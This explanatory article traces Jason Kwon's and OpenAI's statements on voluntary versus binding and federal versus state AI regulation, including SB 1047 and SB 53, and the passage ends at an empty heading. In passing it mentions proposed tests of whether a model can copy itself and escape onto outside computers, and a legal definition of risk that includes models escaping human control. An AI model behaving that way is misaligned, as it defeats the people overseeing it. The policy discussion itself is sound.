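# Jason Kwon's position on federal and state regulation of AI

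## Who Jason Kwon is and what he told policymakers in 2023

Jason Kwon is the chief strategy officer of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. In 2023 he was its general counsel, or top lawyer. In both jobs he has spoken publicly about whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI in the United States, and whether the rules should be binding or voluntary. He has made few statements on this himself. OpenAI has issued many more, often under other people's names, and the two are easy to confuse.

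Jason Kwon oversees OpenAI's policy, legal, risk, social impact research, people and international work, according to Stanford Law School's speaker biography, *Jason Kwon*. He began as a software engineer and product manager. As a lawyer, he worked at the firm Goodwin, the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and Y Combinator Continuity, an investment fund tied to the startup accelerator that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, once ran. Another biography, GASA's *Jason Kwon*, adds marketing and communications to his responsibilities, but this is probably out of date because Hazelbaker takes over communications in early December 2026 and reports to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Forlini's *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* (2026). Kwon was among the executives who covered for Fidji Simo, one of the company's top managers, when she went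 on leave in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). Others also speak for OpenAI on regulation, including Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer.

### What preemption means

Federal preemption is the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, or bars states from legislating on a subject at all. For example, Georgia's statute sets a minimum wage of $5.15 an hour, but the federal minimum of $7.25 overrides it for most workers. California's minimum is more than twice the federal one, and it stands because Congress wrote the federal wage as a floor. If Congress had instead barred states from setting their own minimum wages, California's would be invalid too, even though employers could obey both laws by paying the higher wage.

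When people argue about preemption in AI, they usually mean that last, broader kind. They often treat three claims as one: that Washington should lead, that a given state bill is bad, and that Congress should override state laws. Someone can easily hold one of these views without holding the others.

Someone can want the federal government to lead on AI regulation and still accept states adding their own rules, as California does with wages. They can also object to a state bill because it is badly written, without opposing the next one, or while objecting just as much to the same text in Congress. Wanting Congress to override state laws goes much further than either position, because it would remove good state laws along with bad ones. The usual argument for doing so is the "patchwork", the industry's word for many differing state AI laws that apply at once. A patchwork does raise costs for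 a company that sells one product in fifty states, but complaining about it does not necessarily mean asking Congress to override state laws.

The distinction matters for Kwon because the later evidence comes from different kinds of sources. He signed a letter in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill on safety duties for the largest models, and he posted in 2025 about SB 53, a California law on safety disclosure. But OpenAI's 2025 request for preemption has someone else's name on it.

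### The panel of 9 May 2023

The earliest of his statements concerns the other question, whether rules should be binding. On 9 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, Kwon spoke at a policy summit in Washington hosted by BSA, a trade group for business software companies. BSA's chief executive, Victoria Espinel, interviewed him, and Fox News (2023) quoted a few sentences from the conversation.

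When asked for his message to policymakers, Kwon said that regulation "first starts with trying to get to some kind of standards". These "could start with industry standards", and decisions could come later about "whether or not to make those compulsory". He gave the example of a benchmark, a fixed set of tests that anyone can run against a model. It might measure how often the model produces toxic output "when you really, really try very hard" to make it.

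He also said a "good first step" would be to find ways for policymakers to have "as good information as possible", which might involve "voluntary reporting" of systems "about to come online". No federal body then existed to test such systems. Later that year, the government set one up, the US AI Safety Institute, inside the standards agency NIST. Now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it tests frontier models, the most capable general models of their time. Its first agreements with OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, in 2024, were voluntary, similar to what Kwon had suggested.

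Fox News summed this up in a photo caption as a recommendation of voluntary industry standards, "not government mandates". On standards, that wording, which is the outlet's own, goes somewhat further than what Kwon said. His quoted words put industry standards first and leave open whether compulsion should follow. The article's opening sentence is more precise, since it has him arguing that the best way is not to *start* with government mandates. The caption alone implies that he ruled mandates out, but nothing in the quotations does.

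The framing is fair on reporting, though, because Kwon himself used the word "voluntary" for it and said nothing in the quoted passage about making reporting compulsory later.

There is a little more support for the outlet's version. BSA, which hosted the conversation, posted an extract from the story on its website (Kasperowicz, 2023, *OpenAI GC Discusses AI Regulation During BSA Transform Summit*) and kept the sentence saying that Kwon "recommended voluntary, industry-led standards for AI". BSA had heard the whole conversation and evidently didn't find that sentence embarrassing or wrong. This is weak evidence, since a software trade group has its own reasons to like the message, but it suggests that the conversation was friendlier to voluntary measures than the quotations alone are.

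In the quotations, Kwon doesn't mention states or say that Washington should lead. He spoke of "policymakers and the government"; "federal policymakers" is the reporter's phrase. His quoted remarks from the panel therefore don't show early support for preemption.

### What Altman asked the Senate for

A week later, on 16 May, Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee and seemed to favor a different policy. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he called regulation of AI "essential" and asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". A broad group of experts and organizations would write the safety standards and keep them up to date.

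He went further under questioning, as the rush transcript shows in Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether tools like OpenAI's should need a license. "We've been calling for this," Altman answered, and he said the company would be enthusiastic about a new agency. When Senator John Kennedy asked for concrete rules, Altman gave him a list:

- an agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and can take the license away;
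- safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before release, for instance on whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers;
- audits by independent experts, on top of checks by the company and the agency.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, praised Altman to reporters as "night and day compared to other CEOs". The newsletter *Understanding AI* quoted the remark in *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, but judged the licensing plan not "ready for prime time".

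The hearing supports some of that criticism, because the proposal depended on where the threshold would be set and Altman had no settled answer. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model would be easiest to set, but one based on what the model can do would be more accurate. When pressed for examples, he first offered to follow up later, then named models that can manipulate people's beliefs and models that can help create new biological agents. He wanted lighter rules for startups, researchers and open-source developers below the threshold. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, also supported an agency but warned that heavy rules could keep small competitors out while changing little else. Altman had addressed that sort of worry moments earlier, saying the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others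 in the lead.

Altman made his most important qualification in an exchange with Senator Mazie Hirono, who doubted that problems like fake images required a licensing scheme. He agreed with her, saying that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He meant it for the approach to artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities, and added that this "may take a long time".

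### Did they contradict each other?

The argument that Kwon and OpenAI's chief executive differed rests on what they said in Washington within eight days of each other. Kwon, then general counsel, proposed beginning with industry standards and perhaps voluntary reporting, while the chief executive proposed an agency with the power to shut a company's work down. Senator Dick Durbin said at the chief executive's hearing that he couldn't recall large companies coming before Congress to "plead with us to regulate them", a description that would hardly fit Kwon's panel.

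Kwon and Altman may not have disagreed, because they were talking about different models. Kwon's examples were toxic output and bias, which were problems with the chatbot people were already using. Altman proposed a license for systems that didn't exist yet. A person could consistently believe that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model that spring, needed only benchmarks and that a far stronger model would need a license.

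Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, similarly said in July 2023 that the company was not "pushing" for licenses and wanted them only for models beyond GPT-4. Her statement is hard to reconcile with the tone of "we've been calling for this", but its substance matches what Altman told Hirono. It also makes the remote future he described sound nearer, since the model after GPT-4 was the next one OpenAI would build.

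Kwon suggested voluntary reporting for systems "about to come online", meaning the next ones. If the licensing threshold were just above GPT-4, some of those systems would exceed it, and Kwon and Altman would have been proposing different treatment for the same models. But their proposals can still be reconciled, because Kwon called better information a first step. A government without a licensing agency could ask for reports that year and require licenses once it had set one up.

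The voluntary commitments of July 2023 look like an example of this sequence. Seven companies, including OpenAI, promised the White House that they would test models before release, with outside experts taking part, and share information about risks with the government. They faced no legal penalty for breaking these promises. The White House published the commitments as a stopgap until regulation covered much the same ground, and several applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other models already released. Kwon had described the voluntary stage in May but left open whether binding rules would follow.

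Altman and Kwon still differed modestly on existing models. Altman told Senator Josh Hawley that "some regulation would be quite wise" on AI that manipulates voters, and he favored requiring people to label generated images. Both ideas could apply to the AI of the time. Kwon was asked for his message on regulation, but he is not on record that week as wanting any binding rule for existing systems. Even IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, who told Graham that she didn't think a new agency was necessary, wanted the law to require impact assessments for high-risk uses. On this evidence, Kwon was the most cautious of the three about legal duties for existing products.

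So "different stages, different models" is the better reading, and it accounts for most of the gap. But it attributes to Kwon a view about advanced systems that his quoted words don't contain. He may have agreed with all of Altman's testimony, though the panel remarks don't establish whether he did.

The company's position also changed over time. In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate and warned that ill-considered rules could leave American AI "slowed down" (Fortune, 2025). In September 2026 Lehane wrote that AI which speeds up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", as quoted in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Shah, 2026). Neither statement is evidence of what Kwon thought in 2023.

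State law hardly came up at the 2023 hearing. Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Congress had never passed a preemptive federal law on online privacy. Marcus, arguing for global coordination, said that Missouri and California might have different rules and that companies might then have to train extra models at great expense. Altman spoke next and said he wanted to "echo support" for Marcus and that "the US should lead here and do things first". He meant that the United States should lead other countries, not that Washington should lead the states, and he went straight on to discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency and standards that other countries could join. He did not ask for state laws to be overridden.

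## The letter Kwon signed against California's SB 1047

On 21 August 2024, while California's legislature was considering SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) sent the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, a letter marked "OPPOSE". Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, signed it, and it is the fullest statement on state and federal regulation in his own name. Because he wrote throughout as "we", the company, the letter is good evidence of a position he was willing to sign but weaker evidence that he had worked it out himself.

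### What the bill required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered companies that trained such models further, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described the targeted models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

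The bill's purpose was to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes by a model acting with little human oversight, if the result was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. A developer would have had to:

- secure the model against theft before training it, build a way to shut it down fully, and publish a safety and security protocol (with redactions) on how it would test the model and control the risks;
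- assess before release whether the model could cause a critical harm, add safeguards, and hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The attorney general would have enforced the bill by suing. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or put public safety at imminent risk, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just over the threshold, that means about $10 million and then $30 million. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) gave maximum fines of $50,000 and $100,000, but in the final text those applied to auditors and to operators of large computing clusters.

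A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's updates to the computing threshold, its rules for audits and its safety guidance. An earlier version of the bill also had a Frontier Model Division, a state office that developers would have reported to. Wiener removed the division in the August amendments but kept the board.

### National security and scarce experts

Kwon argued mainly that national security is the federal government's responsibility. He wrote that regulation of frontier models had to be "shaped and implemented at the federal level". He thought the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was best left to bodies with the right expertise, such as the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and the new US AI Safety Institute.

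Wiener answered that the bill would strengthen national security by making companies test their products thoroughly, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. That doesn't fully answer Kwon, who was asking who is competent to judge such tests. A state attorney general is not an obvious choice for deciding whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

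SB 1047 would have required any state guidance or audit rule to be consistent with guidance from the AI Safety Institute and NIST, and developers to take that guidance into account. Its safety duties would not have applied where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract. California would have enforced the law, with federal technical guidance as its minimum.

Kwon also warned that states would compete with Washington for "scarce talent and resources" and dilute what expertise there was. This is plausible, since few people understand both weapons and large AI models. But the board had only one seat each for experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity, and filling those would have drawn few people from federal agencies. The yearly audits would probably have needed more specialists than the board. The argument is stronger if ten or twenty states each set up their own boards and audits,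 so it depends on the next argument.

### The patchwork and the threat to leave

Kwon wrote that federal policies "rather than a patchwork of state laws" would foster innovation and help the United States lead on global standards. At the time, the patchwork was mostly a prediction, at least for this kind of rule. Brice described SB 1047 as the first US bill of its kind, so no other state had a catastrophic-risk statute it could conflict with, and Kwon named no specific conflict. His worry makes sense as one about later laws, with states such as New York or Texas choosing different thresholds and tests.

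Wiener conceded part of this. "I agree that ideally Congress would handle this," he wrote, but Congress had not done so and he doubted that it would. *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024), by two former OpenAI employees, added that if Congress ever did pass a law, it could preempt California's. Under one clause, the bill would not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". The clause adds little legally, because valid federal law would override state law anyway. But the point about preemption is a fair reply to Kwon, because a California law in 2024 would not have stopped Congress from replacing it with a national one in 2025.

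Kwon also warned that the bill would slow innovation and lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs" to leave the state. He quoted Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Brice reported that Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the bill covered any company doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered.

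Moving out of California would not have exempted a company from the law, but Lofgren also raised the possibility of companies withholding models from the state. A company could have avoided the law by keeping its best models out of California, though it would have lost a very large market. Saunders and Kokotajlo called such fears "contrived" and pointed out that OpenAI had said much the same about the European Union's AI Act but hadn't left. One precedent doesn't settle the question, but Kwon offered less evidence than they did. He gave no estimate of what compliance would cost and no example of a company that planned to leave.

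### Telephones and the internet

Near the end of the letter, Kwon compared AI to the telephone and the internet. He wrote that the federal government rather than the states "primarily" regulates those technologies, and that AI should be treated the same way.

The word "primarily" makes the history defensible, but it is an odd choice for a letter against a state bill. The Communications Act of 1934 put calls between states under a federal commission and left calls within a state largely to state regulators, who set the price of local service for decades. California has also regulated the internet. In 2018 it passed its own consumer privacy law and a net neutrality law, written by Wiener, that bars internet providers from blocking or slowing selected sites. The providers' trade groups sued, arguing that federal law overrode the net neutrality law, and in 2022 a federal appeals court refused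 to block it. Wiener cited privacy and net neutrality as cases where California had led in his office's response to the veto of SB 1047, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

So regulating AI "in the same way" would leave the states a good deal to do. Kwon could have made a stronger case for his conclusion by pointing out a difference between AI and the telephone, though it weakens his analogy. Regulators could treat a call from Los Angeles to San Diego differently from a call to Chicago, but a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so one state's rules on training affect customers in all the others.

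### Did the letter criticize "a single provision"?

Wiener also complained that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill". Taken literally, this is wrong, because Kwon named the safety and security protocols, the attorney general's role and the Board of Frontier Models.

Wiener was right in substance, though. Kwon's objection to all three was that a state would be in charge. He did not write that the protocols were too demanding, that the threshold was in the wrong place or that the penalties were too high, and he did not mention the audits, the shutdown requirement or the whistleblower protections. He supported the bill's goal of ensuring that companies develop and deploy frontier systems safely. Almost none of the letter's objections would have applied if Congress had taken up the same text. OpenAI might still have opposed such a federal law, since it may have had other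 objections that it didn't need to raise against the state bill.

Anthropic, by contrast, objected to particular parts of an earlier version of the bill, such as the attorney general's power to sue for negligence before any disaster happened. Brice reported that after the bill was amended, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its harms, though it still worried about broad enforcement and heavy reporting duties.

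### What Kwon left to the states

Kwon accepted that there was "a role for states to play". He said they could write "targeted" policies on bias in hiring and on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), and help build data centers and power plants. Helping with construction is support for the industry more than regulation. The policies on hiring and deepfakes would regulate particular uses of AI and leave the safety of the most capable models to the federal government.

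In the letter, Kwon asked California's legislature not to pass SB 1047. He did not mention "preemption" or ask Congress to cancel state laws or forbid new ones. A letter to a state senator would be a strange place for that request, so its absence isn't strong evidence that he opposed the idea. His reasons also apply beyond SB 1047. If national security requires federal control of frontier models, a better-written California bill would be open to the same objection. In this respect, he was objecting in principle to state regulation of frontier models, a position close to wanting preemption. He was not entirely consistent about how strong the principle was. Early in the letter he said frontier regulation must be federal, but by the end he said the federal government "should lead".

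### The federal measures he relied on

Kwon's argument that California should leave the matter to the federal government was more persuasive if the federal government was acting. He cited President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the AI Safety Institute and several bills in Congress, along with international declarations and the White House voluntary commitments.

Kwon wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" the executive order, which he said included voluntary commitments. He conflated the two. The companies made their commitments in July 2023, and the president issued the order three months later, with no company signing it. The order was in one respect tougher than Kwon suggested, because it required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047, to report their safety test results to the government. But a president can revoke an executive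 order without Congress, and Republicans had already promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal this one. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, five months after the letter.

The bills in Congress were a weaker substitute than the letter suggested. Kwon introduced them as bills "to regulate frontier AI models" and then named three that OpenAI had endorsed. McKay, in *OpenAI Backs Three Key Senate AI Bills*, set out what each would do:

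| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Put the AI Safety Institute into law, to develop standards, tests and guidelines |
| CREATE AI Act | Give researchers and students access to computing power and data |
| NSF AI Education Act | Pay for scholarships and AI training |

As McKay described them, none of these bills would have required developers to test their models or hold back dangerous ones. Only the first had much to do with safety. Saunders and Kokotajlo called the federal efforts "woefully inadequate" for this reason, and they were right on the substance. All three bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, though House members reintroduced the CREATE AI Act later that year.

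The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In 2024, the institute had no power to stop a company from releasing a model, whereas SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general ask a court to do so.

Even without knowing how the election would turn out, Kwon could have known that he was comparing a binding state bill with an order that the next president might cancel and three bills that Congress might never pass.

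### The former employees and the staff

William Saunders had been on OpenAI's technical staff and Daniel Kokotajlo on its policy staff. They wrote that they had resigned because they had lost trust that the company would develop AI safely and honestly. Their letter to Governor Gavin Newsom and the legislature's leaders is dated 22 August, the day after Kwon's.

Their main charge was that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, including in his 2023 Senate testimony, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". They added that SB 1047 mostly covered what OpenAI had already promised voluntarily. The main difference, they said, was that the company would have to show the public it was keeping its word.

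An OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that the company strongly disagreed with "the mischaracterization of our position" and referred the outlet to Kwon's letter. The objection has some merit, because Altman had asked Congress for a federal agency and could support that while opposing a state bill without contradicting himself. But he had also asked for the agency to issue licenses and be able to revoke them, and SB 1047 had no licensing. OpenAI was opposing a California bill milder than Altman's proposal while endorsing federal bills that were milder still. Kwon's letter explains why OpenAI preferred federal regulation, but not why it had stopped asking for anything like what Altman had proposed.

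Three weeks earlier, Kwon had signed another letter, to five US senators who had asked about safety at OpenAI. He told them that the company was "dedicated to implementing rigorous safety protocols at every stage", NDTV reported. OpenAI also said it would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research over several years. It pledged not to enforce agreements that barred current and former employees from criticizing it, except where the agreement bound both sides. The senators had no penalty to impose if OpenAI broke these promises, whereas SB 1047 would have let the state penalize it for breaking safety protocols like those Kwon described.

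Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that OpenAI had told them to sign away their right to criticize it or risk losing equity worth millions of dollars. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reports that after the news site Vox covered the practice and AI workers published an open letter about it, an Assembly committee recommended stronger whistleblower protections, which were added to Wiener's bill. OpenAI told The Markup that it had removed the terms.

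OpenAI told its staff that they were free to sign a petition in support of SB 1047. In 2025, during an argument over SB 53, Kwon shared a tweet showing that message, according to the LessWrong post *OpenAI #15*. *OpenAI #15* jokes that the message "raises questions answered by the Tweet", presumably because staff who felt free to sign would not need to be told. That seems a little harsh. When an employer publicly opposes a bill, its employees may well wonder whether they can support it, so a plain yes is useful. The message counts in the company's favor, but only a little compared with the earlier threat to people's equity.

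The petition was probably the September statement by about 120 current and former employees of leading AI companies, described in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The signatories wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for such companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. They included Jan Leike, who had resigned from OpenAI after helping lead its work on controlling AI smarter than people. The total includes employees of several companies and people who had already left, so it doesn't measure how free OpenAI's own staff felt.

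### The votes and the veto

The legislature passed the bill despite the letter. The Assembly approved it on 28 August by 49 votes to 15, as Senator Scott Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The Senate gave final approval the next day by 29 to 9, according to his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The Senate had passed an earlier version 32 to 1, so opposition had grown over the summer but was still small.

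Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's threshold, writing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether the setting was high-risk or the data sensitive. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

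Wiener replied that the governor was complaining both that the bill "doesn't go far enough" and that it "goes too far". The two complaints are compatible, since a rule can miss dangerous small models and still burden harmless uses of big ones. The bill let the state change the computing threshold starting in 2027, but it could not have covered a cheap but dangerous model, because the $100 million minimum would have stayed, adjusted for inflation.

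Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI wanted, but not for Kwon's main reason. Although he shared Kwon's concern about innovation, he wrote that he disagreed with those who say California has no role in regulating the technology's "potential national security implications". He added that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and promised to work with the legislature on another attempt.

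## What Kwon said about SB 53, checked against the record

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Newsom appointed a group of experts, who in June 2025 recommended more disclosure by AI companies, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on those recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Eleven days later, Kwon wrote on X that OpenAI had not opposed the bill.

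### What the law requires

SB 53 mostly requires AI companies to tell the public how they handle catastrophic risks and then to do what they said. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

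The law covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, the same figure as in SB 1047. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have to:

- publish a "frontier AI framework" on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days;
- publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators took part;
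- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally;
- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, and alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger;
- let employees who work on these risks raise concerns anonymously, and not retaliate against those who go to the authorities.

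Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts about each model, but they must also report incidents and may not retaliate against whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large frontier developers.

SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's rules on shutdowns, audits and unsafe releases. If a company's framework promises to withhold dangerous models, the state can penalize it for breaking the promise, but the company decides what to promise. The law emphasizes transparency, but CalMatters (2025) reported shortly before the law took effect on 1 January 2026 that nobody could obtain the incident reports through a public records request.

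### Kwon's claim

On 10 October 2025, Nathan Calvin accused OpenAI on X of trying to weaken SB 53 and of using a subpoena to intimidate him. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, which had co-sponsored the bill. In a reply that day, which *OpenAI #15* reproduces, Kwon wrote, "We did not oppose SB53; we provided comments for harmonization with other standards." He repeated in a later post that OpenAI "did not oppose" the bill.

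He supported this by pointing out that OpenAI had been among the first to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice, voluntary commitments that developers of general-purpose models can use to show they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. He added that OpenAI was "still one of a few labs" testing its models with CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute.

Both facts count in OpenAI's favor on safety generally, but neither shows what the company did about SB 53. Two months earlier, OpenAI had cited the EU code and its work with CAISI as reasons for California to excuse developers like itself from state rules.

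Kwon's post was also OpenAI's official answer to Calvin's accusations. When Goldman (2025) reported on them in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, OpenAI referred her to the post.

### The lists of supporters and opponents

The legislature's lists of supporters and opponents are consistent with Kwon's claim. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) does not list OpenAI as a supporter or opponent as of 9 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing two days later, doesn't list it either.

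California has a middle option, "oppose unless amended", which the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet chose on SB 53. A company that wanted large changes and was prepared to fight the bill without them would naturally have chosen it too, but OpenAI didn't. In 2024, by contrast, Kwon's letter on SB 1047 was marked "OPPOSE".

The lists have gaps, though. Anthropic is missing from the Senate's list, even though the Assembly committee quoted its letter of support two days later. The committee also warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. A bigger problem is that a company can try to change a bill without registering a position with the legislature, for instance by writing to the governor.

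### The letter to Newsom

OpenAI did write to the governor. Lehane (2025) wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025 in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, and OpenAI (2025) announced the letter the next day. The letter doesn't name SB 53, but it discusses state rules on frontier model safety, which the legislature was considering at the time.

He asked California to consider a developer "compliant with its state requirements" if it signed a "parallel regulatory framework" like the EU code or entered "a safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. In its announcement, OpenAI gave CAISI as the example of such an agency.

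Lehane's best argument was about duplication. The EU code, he wrote, already created requirements similar to many that California was considering, and writing two sets of documents about the same risks costs money without obviously making anyone safer. State laws had also begun to differ, as Kwon had predicted in 2024. New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, which required companies to report incidents within 72 hours, while SB 53 allows 15 days. But OpenAI's proposal would not have fixed that, because excusing a company from California's requirements would not change its duties in New York. A company can also meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours.

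His other arguments fit SB 53 less well. He wrote that federal and international bodies could do safety testing "that a state simply cannot do", because such testing needs secret information and national security expertise. That's probably true, but SB 53 didn't ask California to test any models. Under the closest provision, outside auditors would check from 2030 whether companies were following their own safety protocols, according to *SB 53* (2025), the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Lehane also asked the state to spare startups, but the committee's July amendments had already limited the bill to companies with more than $100 million in yearly revenue.

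### What OpenAI would still have had to do

OpenAI, which earned far more than $500 million a year, would itself have qualified under the request by either route. According to the letter, it had formally committed to letting CAISI evaluate its models and had announced the previous week that it intended to sign the EU code.

If California had written Lehane's request into SB 53 as he worded it, state law would not have required OpenAI to publish a safety framework, publish a risk summary when releasing a new model, report safety incidents to the state, or send the state summaries of internal risks. The attorney general could not have penalized OpenAI for ignoring its existing framework. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would not have applied to OpenAI either, though general laws against fraud still would have.

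The whistleblower rules are harder to judge. Lehane wrote "state requirements" without making an exception, so his words, taken literally, would remove these rules too. But he was discussing "frontier model safety", and California could reasonably have treated employee protections as a separate subject. On the reading most generous to OpenAI, the whistleblower rules would have been the only part of SB 53 that still applied to it.

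Its duties to anyone else would have depended on which route it took. Signatories to the EU code have to write a safety framework, assess the gravest risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These duties overlap with SB 53's and are in places more detailed. The main loss would have been public disclosure. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, noted that companies make their EU disclosures privately to a government agency, whereas SB 53's are less detailed but public. California also could not have enforced the code. Because Lehane's condition was only that a company sign the code, one that signed and then broke it would still have counted as compliant in California.

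A company using the CAISI route would have had far fewer obligations. OpenAI had agreed to evaluations of capabilities relevant to national security, which may well reveal more than a published summary would about, for example, a model's usefulness for making biological weapons. But letting an agency test a model is different from having to publish safety plans or report accidents. This is the weakest part of the request, because a company could have replaced a binding law with a voluntary agreement that it was free to leave.

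### What California accepted instead

The signed law does include a much narrower way to comply through federal rules. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if its standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A developer can then tell the office that it will follow the federal rule, and California will accept this as compliance with the law's section on incidents.

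This differs in several ways from what Lehane wanted. It doesn't affect the framework, the model reports or the whistleblower protections, and it doesn't accept the EU code. A private agreement with CAISI would not be enough, since the state has to designate a published standard. The developer also has to meet that standard, because failing to do so is a violation under the California Legislature's text of SB 53.

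Another clause suspends the law where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body. This clause wouldn't have helped OpenAI much either, because a company can let CAISI test a model and still publish a safety framework.

OpenAI may nonetheless deserve some credit for the clause on federal rules. The committee's September analysis, written after the amendments of 5 September, includes the clause, but its July summary of the bill has nothing like it. Lehane wrote to the governor between the two. Encode told CalMatters, in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, that the governor's office helped shape the final amendments. OpenAI's letter may therefore have had an effect, but this is far from proof, because trade groups were pressing for changes at the same time.

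The legislature also weakened the bill by dropping the 2030 audits, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said these changes were meant to address opponents' concerns.

### Gutting the bill or harmonizing it

Calvin wrote that OpenAI had been "trying to gut the bill" by asking for its requirements to be waived for companies that did evaluation work with the federal government. In *OpenAI #14*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the request "very close to saying California should have no AI safety regulations at all". He quoted Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who objected that Lehane had equated the EU code, which Brundage called "imperfect but real regulation", with a voluntary agreement to run some tests.

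After Newsom signed the law, Lehane described OpenAI's role very differently, writing that the company had "worked to improve SB 53". Calvin said he laughed out loud at that claim. Lehane also wrote that the final version had "a clearer path to harmonize California's standards with federal ones" and that OpenAI wanted a single federal approach, perhaps built on CAISI, rather than a patchwork.

Lehane's account has some merit. He didn't ask Newsom to veto the bill, and his proposal would have left it in force for any company that had neither signed the EU code nor made a federal agreement. That could have pushed a reluctant company to do one or the other, and he argued that states should "encourage and incentivize" developers to work with expert agencies. When he wrote, the bill also still included audits and larger fines. After amendments removed the audits and narrowed the bill to the biggest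 companies, OpenAI's complaints looked even weaker, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out.

But the incentive would have been badly designed. Any large developer could have escaped SB 53 by making a voluntary agreement with a friendly agency, and OpenAI had already made one. Harmonization normally means aligning overlapping rules so that one report can satisfy two regulators, and California did something like this for incident reports. Lehane's version would have excused a company from publishing safety plans because it had agreed to something else. So Calvin and Mowshowitz are right about the effect, whatever OpenAI's motive was.

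OpenAI's preference for federal rules didn't require such a request. Anthropic also told the legislature that Washington would ideally handle frontier safety "instead of a patchwork of state regulations", but it supported SB 53 because "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington".

### The demand for Encode's documents

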